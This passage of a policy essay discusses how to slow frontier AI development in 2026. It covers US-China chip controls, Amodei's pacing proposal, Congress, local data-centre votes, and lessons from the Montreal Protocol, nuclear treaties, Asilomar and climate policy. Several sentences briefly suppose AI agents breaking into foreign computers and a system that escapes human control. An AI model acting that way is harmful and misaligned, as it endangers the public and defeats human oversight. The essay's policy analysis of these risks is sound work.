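Anthropic argues that they are more likely to do so with a secure lead than in a close race, and thinks that closing the loopholes could give them a lead of 12 to 24 months. Qian doubts that any lead would feel secure, because people who worry about China keep finding new reasons for concern. They cite its abundant electricity, for example, although electricity cannot make up for missing chips. They also cite the Chinese researchers who have gone home, although 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there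 in 2025.

Some safety rules would reduce the American lead over China much more than others. Astral Codex Ten estimates that laws requiring companies to test models and disclose their safety policies add 1 to 2% to the cost of training. If each doubling of computing power is worth three months of progress, having 2% less sets a developer back by about three days. A real slowdown would reduce the lead more. Giving up half of all computing power would set American developers back by about three months, and a compulsory 60-day wait could reduce their lead by up to two months for each new model.

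But if frontier AI development slowed in the United States, Chinese developers would also have less to learn from, so ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own developers. If so, stricter chip controls would help pace AI development but may not be necessary.

This argument holds only while Chinese developers follow American ones. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason was that copying can narrow the gap with competitors but makes it hard to overtake them. A Chinese company that succeeded with its own methods would have less reason to slow down when the Americans did.

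### Bargaining power or containment

Supporters also hope that the controls will lead China to negotiate. Anthropic expects talks on safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. Critics answer that controls convince China that American concern about safety is a pretext for holding it back.

The trust dilemma from the first section shows how both could be right. With the original payoffs, China would pace if it were more than 50% confident that the United States would. Chip controls make racing alone less rewarding. If that payoff falls from 2 to 1.5, China needs only 40% confidence. But if mutual pacing under the controls would keep China in second place, it might value that outcome at 2.5 instead of 3. That change alone would raise the required confidence to 67%. If both payoffs change, the threshold returns to 50%, so the controls have no net effect on it. The controls could do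 harm if they also made China less confident in American promises.

If the United States offered to relax the controls, and access to chips raised the value of mutual pacing for China from 3 to 4, one-third confidence would be enough. But Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out that offer. The United States has been willing to bargain with controls. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, it suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, as Swanson (2025) describes in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. That concession was part of a trade dispute and brought no promise about AI safety.

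Chinese commentators treated the September calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes several who attribute the same motive to the executives who want to slow down and the officials who do not. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the American companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thinks Americans assume that other countries would treat them the way they treat other countries. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

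A state newspaper chooses which experts it quotes, so the article is poor evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. But Amodei's essay gave the experts grounds for criticism, because it called for both pacing and tighter chip controls. A proposal that asked both countries to slow down without calling for tighter controls would be harder to dismiss on those grounds.

### What Congress can pass

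The Trump administration prefers self-regulation, as in the White House Accord, and its allies in Congress have defended that approach. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies can regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

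Amodei's essay of 30 November is the most detailed proposal from a developer. It rests on five principles, which the progressive news site Common Dreams summarises:

- Developers assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access.
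- Developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one.
- Developers meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models' capabilities further.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but fears a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little.

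Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, objects that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. If developers went through four generations of AI models during a takeoff, the plan's wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation would add eight to 12 months. Gan's common rule still left a high chance of catastrophe with a delay of up to 12 months. A law on waiting might achieve less, because it would not require developers to do safety research, which the developers in Gan's model do throughout.

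Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticise the reliance on testing. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future, so case-by-case approval could give dangerous work official endorsement. Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, likes much of the essay but doubts Anthropic's intentions. He says the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent.

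Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The pause would not depend on regulators judging each model correctly. But it would bind only developers under American jurisdiction, so it would be sufficient only if foreign developers could not continue without the American ones. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that Chinese companies would slow down a good deal but not stop.

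The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects of both proposals. The podcast host Rob Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Wiblin names three Republicans, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, who have already led efforts to act on AI. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. He thinks 60 votes are achievable, but not yet a supermajority for rules strong enough to slow the race.

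Congress can legislate without having to override a veto if it passes measures that the president will sign, or attaches them to a bill that he cannot easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill. It can also refuse to confirm officials, and question company staff under oath about what they are training. Wiblin expects bipartisan majorities for requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft and for strengthening export controls. Amodei backs three chip-control bills. The measures that can most easily pass Congress are therefore mostly ones that slow China, while those that would slow American developers face a veto.

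Wiblin thinks only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in would change this, and he urges people to draft good legislation before one happens. A bill prepared in advance could then tip the outcome, although the same bill would fail today.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November, without waiting for Congress, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to CNBC's count, as reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

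These votes restrict the physical infrastructure that AI depends on, which no voluntary pledge has done. But a company that loses one site can look for another, and a town that objects to its water bill may accept a better cooling system. The measures would slow frontier AI development only if so many places adopted them that developers ran short of sites, and even then the shortage would not make anyone spend more on safety. Their larger effect may be on politicians, who now have evidence that opposing the industry wins votes.

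The main actors and the obstacles they can create are:

| Who | What they can block | How others can get past them |
|---|---|---|
| 41 senators | Most bills | 60 votes in the Senate |
| The president | Any bill | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| A Senate majority | The president's nominees | A nominee whom the majority accepts |
| Local voters | A data centre in their area | Another site |
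| The US or Chinese government | A verified agreement between the two | Only by persuading that government |

### What governments wrote down and what they only said

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two countries agreed to start a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House published a fact sheet on the visit's results, and Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. Neither measure limits what anyone may build, but the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers and the intrusion looked like a deliberate attack.

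The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to a Voice of America report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Each side can therefore interpret the agreement as it likes or later deny it.

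Smaller groups have made more written commitments. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The two countries host nearly all frontier development, and the two companies compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

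On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). No state is obliged to comply. The British think tank Chatham House thinks the UN is unlikely to be able to impose such a framework on unwilling powers, and expects the UN's search for consensus to weaken whatever it produces.

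### Why verification is the recurring obstacle

None of these texts provides for one country to inspect the other. Chatham House's explanation is that China cannot accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, while the United States sees no need for one because it can regulate its own companies whenever it wants. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, adds that researchers have made real progress on verification technology, but this does not make inspections acceptable to two governments that increasingly guard their best models as strategic assets.

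Outsiders can make some checks without a country's permission. Epoch AI, for example, estimated the capacity of the Horinger data centre mostly from satellite images. Its researchers measured the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove and therefore how much electricity the site could use, and estimated how many Huawei chips that electricity would run. They compared their power estimate, 286 megawatts for four buildings, with the capacity of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). A large data centre is therefore hard to hide. But its cooling towers look much the same whether the chips inside are used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model, so satellites cannot show whether a country is pacing its AI development.

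Counting a whole country's chips is much harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two independent methods, but its analysts trust the figure only to within a factor of ten. IFP's estimate is 4.6 million. The gap of 1.8 million equals about 22 sites the size of Horinger, though some of it may come from growth between the two counts. The largest unknowns are how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad and how many they smuggle.

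Export controls make one of these unknowns worse. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, depends on tracing nearly all existing chips, and a full Chinese account would have to include the smuggled ones. That account would show the US government where its laws had been broken, so Chinese companies would have good reason to leave chips off it. An amnesty for declared chips could remove that reason, but supporters of controls would resist it because it would reward the smugglers.

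The effect is the opposite for rented chips. Under the November rule, suppliers must ask foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If companies keep honest records, the United States will know much more about Chinese computing power outside China, but no more about computing power inside it.

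Leicht expects governments to accept intrusive checks only after a crisis, and then only narrow ones that negotiators can agree on within days. He therefore advises preparing small, separable measures now. For example, inspectors could count chips at registered sites without seeing model weights. Even this would require both China and the United States to let inspectors in.

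## Lessons from other dangerous technologies

Governments have restrained dangerous technologies before, and some have even let a rival's inspectors in. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best candidate for a single intervention that solved such a problem.

### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, destroy this ozone. As amended, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (PacLII, 1987) gave rich countries until 1996 to stop using the main CFCs, apart from a few essential uses, and ended the remaining production for poorer countries in 2010. Countries have now eliminated more than 99% of the controlled substances, according to *World Ozone Day* (Down To Earth,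 2025), and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. Unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole the largest in a decade, but *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that American government scientists still expect the hole to recover.

*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) attributes much of this success to a combination of threats and rewards. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty within a year of its taking effect. Bans on exports and on products containing CFCs followed. From 1990, rich members also covered poorer members' extra costs of complying, which came to more than $2.5 billion by 2009.

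Available substitutes made both easier. The companies that produced CFCs were best placed to produce the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. A panel of industry experts and regulators advised governments on which uses had a substitute. Companies therefore knew that inventing a substitute would probably lead to a tighter limit, and so to more customers.

Members never had to carry out the trade threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that it was credible because members wanted to keep production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

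### Why joining became the best choice

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models countries that restrict trade with anyone who does not help supply a shared benefit. In a simplified version with 11 countries, trade in the restricted goods is worth 1 per partner, and members and outsiders each trade only within their own group. If *k* of the other ten countries have joined, a country has *k* trading partners if it joins and 10 − *k* if it stays out. Joining is better when the difference, 2*k* − 10, exceeds the net cost of giving up CFCs.

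Suppose this cost is 12 without substitutes and 5 with them, and that payments from other countries cover 4 of it:

| Measures in place | Net cost of joining | Others who must join first |
|---|---|---|
| Trade ban | 12 | No number is enough |
| Trade ban and payments | 8 | All 10 |
| Trade ban and substitutes | 5 | 8 |
| Trade ban, substitutes and payments | 1 | 6 |
| Substitutes and payments | 1 | No number is enough |

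The numbers are invented, but they show why the measures depended on one another. Without the trade ban, countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would save money by staying out no matter how many others joined. The ban turns this into a trust dilemma only if giving up CFCs is cheap enough.

Even with all three measures, no country wants to be among the first few members. The treaty therefore took effect only after countries responsible for at least two thirds of 1986 consumption had ratified it, according to the treaty record published by Qanoon. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses ratification dates to estimate how governments influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg report that Montreal's early members did lead others to join, because of the trade restriction.

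Researchers also tested links between trade and the shared benefit in the laboratory. Groups tried the link more often when a single player could impose it than when it needed enough votes to pass the tipping point, but they succeeded less often and did worse overall.

By the three tests, the trade ban was tipping, given cheap substitutes. It is harder to establish whether the ban was necessary, since nobody can rerun the negotiations without it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, is a rough comparison because it had no trade ban. A country that exceeded its limit only had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period, and it could avoid even this by demanding a looser limit as a condition of staying in. Canada promised to cut its emissions 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2006 they were 28% above that target. However, replacing fossil fuels is much harder than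 replacing CFCs, so the missing ban cannot explain the whole difference between the two treaties' results.

Barrett concludes that a treaty has to get countries to join and comply while requiring them to change a great deal. The Kyoto Protocol attracted members by requiring little of most of them. The White House Accord and the Paris Call have the same weakness, and neither puts those who stay out at much of a disadvantage.

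### A Montreal Protocol for chips

The closest equivalent for AI would be a group of states that sold advanced chips only to countries that accepted a common rule on frontier development. Current American export controls restrict China's access whatever it does about safety, whereas under the Montreal Protocol a country could regain its trade by joining. Even a country that stayed out could escape the restrictions if members determined that it was meeting the limits, as Brack explains in a history of the treaty's trade measures. A chip ban also puts little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, so other states would need a different threat to hold it to the rule.

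Barrett calls the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer "unusually favorable". *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* reports that the harm was easy to explain, scientists agreed on its cause, and some influential states would have gained by acting alone. Leading AI developers, by contrast, say they cannot risk acting alone, and they have no substitute to sell that is both much safer and as profitable as a more capable model.

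Limits based on past activity can encourage countries to increase that activity before the limits are set. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found that countries had increased their CFC output before the negotiations, which would entitle them to higher limits. If governments expected a treaty to cap each country's computing power at its current level, they would have the same reason to buy more chips beforehand.

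### Nuclear tests and weapons

Nuclear arms control consists of several partial agreements, each limited by what its members could check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and instruments then could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers kept testing underground until the early 1990s. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

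The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has good verification. Its network of about 300 monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests. But the treaty has never taken effect, because 44 named states must all ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Any one of those states can therefore block it, whereas the Montreal Protocol needed ratification only by countries responsible for two thirds of consumption of the controlled substances.

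The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. American military protection also made allies less likely to want their own weapons, and supplier countries restricted exports of nuclear technology.

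The agency's inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but they discovered its large secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states have since accepted an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared places. A scheme that counted chips only at registered data centres would also miss chips held elsewhere.

In 1972 the superpowers limited the part of their nuclear arsenals that satellites could count. They froze the number of long-range missile launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Both sides fitted more warheads to their missiles, so their arsenals kept growing within the limit. A cap on computing power would have a similar weakness, because algorithms keep improving and developers could build more capable systems with the same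 computing power.

Later treaties required inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, watched each other do it, and stationed inspectors permanently outside a missile plant in each country. New START, signed in 2010, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. But the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and New START expired in February 2026. Inspections made deeper limits possible while both governments wanted limits, but they could not keep a government in a treaty against its will.

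The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Much of the decline followed the end of the Cold War, so it is hard to say how much the treaties achieved on their own.

### Asilomar

Scientists have also restrained themselves without a treaty. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists, chaired by Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease or antibiotic resistance. Members of the group also postponed their own experiments, whereas the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not promise to slow down.

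In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments had to be done in more secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with doing much to stop research from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks.

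The pause in recombinant DNA research is a weak precedent for commercial restraint. It lasted only about seven months, and most of the researchers depended on public funding. Genentech, the company that pioneered the commercial use of recombinant DNA, was not founded until April 1976, and the federal rules did not bind private companies. Homeland Security Newswire observes that commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific ones may. Its example is Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Many people died as a result.

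Asilomar shows that a small profession can agree to stop briefly while it works out precautions. It is not evidence that restraint prevented a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than scientists had feared, and the government relaxed its rules within a few years.

### Where the comparisons fail

Four differences make it hard to apply these cases to AI:

| | Ozone | Nuclear arms | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
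|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Few producers, many consuming countries | Two superpowers for missiles, nearly all states for proliferation | A small research community | A handful of leading developers, with others months behind |
| Visibility | Air samples reveal emissions | Tests and silos are visible, warheads are not | Scientists publish their work | Data centres are visible, training runs are not |
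| Speed | Phase-out took decades | New weapons took years | Experiments took months or years | Leading models change within months |
| Private profit | Producers could sell substitutes | States own the weapons | Little yet | Tens of billions of dollars a year |

The small number of leading AI developers may help cooperation less than one would expect. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that three countries are too many to cooperate on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others. Cooperation also depends on how much a party gains by breaking an agreement, and in AI that gain may be very large.

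Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is much easier to discover than a secret training run, because banned gases leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later used air samples taken in other countries to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to overcome. Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Open-weight models now trail the leading models by only months, which means many developers could reach a dangerous capability while diplomats were still negotiating a limit on it.

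### What 1,500 climate policies show

Single cases cannot show how often one measure is enough. Climate policy offers better statistical evidence because governments have tried many measures and publish their emissions. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) examines about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced or tightened between 1998 and 2022.

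The researchers studied emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport separately in each country. A statistical model estimated what emissions would have been, given the size of the economy and population, the weather and developments in comparable countries. An algorithm then searched for large, lasting drops below that estimate without any information about when policies began. After finding the drops, the researchers looked for policies that had started or tightened within about two years of each one.

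The algorithm found 69 large cuts, averaging 19%, and the researchers matched 63 of them to at least one policy. About 70% matched two or more. This figure alone is weak evidence for combining policies, because governments adopt so many. If the 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector in each country would have nearly two in any five-year window, so even a drop unrelated to policy would often coincide with two or more.

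Bans and phase-outs in the buildings sector were associated with an average cut of 32% when combined with other measures, but only 13% when used alone. Labels on appliances or cars were associated with large cuts only when combined with other measures.

Taxation, which here includes carbon taxes, fuel taxes and emissions trading, was the only instrument whose effect in every sector was about as large or larger alone than in combination with other instruments. In developed countries' industrial sectors, pricing alone accounted for 43% of the successful interventions. Two thirds of the successes in developing countries' electricity sectors came from subsidies alone, but there were only a few cases. Pricing has often failed in that sector, partly because the prices were too low, according to the OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025).

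The method cannot show how much each policy in a mix contributed. Britain's electricity emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government had set a minimum carbon price. Earlier studies credited the price, but Britain had also announced the end of coal power, tightened pollution standards and supported renewable energy. The method also cannot detect small effects, so the other policies may have helped without causing a large drop.

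Taxes worked alone mainly where profit-seeking companies make the decisions, as they do in AI development, which fits Gan's result about the reward for speed. But a 19% cut in emissions removes roughly 19% of the harm they would have added, whereas a developer that works 19% more slowly may still build a system that escapes control. Even in climate policy, Stechemesser and colleagues estimate that if all 41 countries repeated the average cut once in every sector, they would close only 26% of the gap between expected 2030 emissions and the Paris Agreement's goals.

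### Rules that follow disasters

Another possibility is that no measure can be decisive until a disaster makes governments willing to adopt it. Chatham House argues that international rules have rarely come from foresight alone. It cites the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant and the 2008 financial crash, where experts had long understood the dangers but governments controlled them only after a visible failure.

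Both cases support the claim that crises produce rules, but not that those rules are adequate. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another in an emergency. They did not adopt a treaty on the safety of power plants until 1994, and it relies on review by other members, without penalties. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators more than doubled the minimum amount of high-quality capital that banks must hold. But the United States loosened its rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed five years later.

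Reform does not always require a disaster, however. The biologists at Asilomar acted before any known accident. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol after scientists had discovered the ozone hole, but before anyone could count its victims. People also remember the disasters that led to reform more easily than those that changed little, which makes the link between disaster and reform look more reliable than it is.

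The AI incidents of 2026 only partly fit the pattern. Within four months of the first disclosed break-in, developers had paused some training and signed the White House accord, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. As after Chernobyl, governments agreed to share information before agreeing on limits. But Congress has passed no law restricting frontier development, and President Trump opposes a slowdown. Congress took almost two years after the 2008 crash to pass its main banking reform, so it is too early to conclude that the incidents will not lead to a comparable law.

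Past AI incidents also harmed far fewer people than Chernobyl, which spread radioactive material across Europe, or the financial crash, which cost millions of people their jobs. A larger AI disaster might change more minds, but if it involved a system nobody could control, there might be no chance to write better rules afterwards. A smaller one could make developers hurry, as in the model where each trusts its own safety more than its rival's.

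Preparation can affect how governments use the opportunity a disaster creates. They agreed on the Chernobyl treaties quickly partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency assistance, which negotiators used as a starting point. Those guidelines were voluntary, and before the explosion governments had shown little interest in making them binding.
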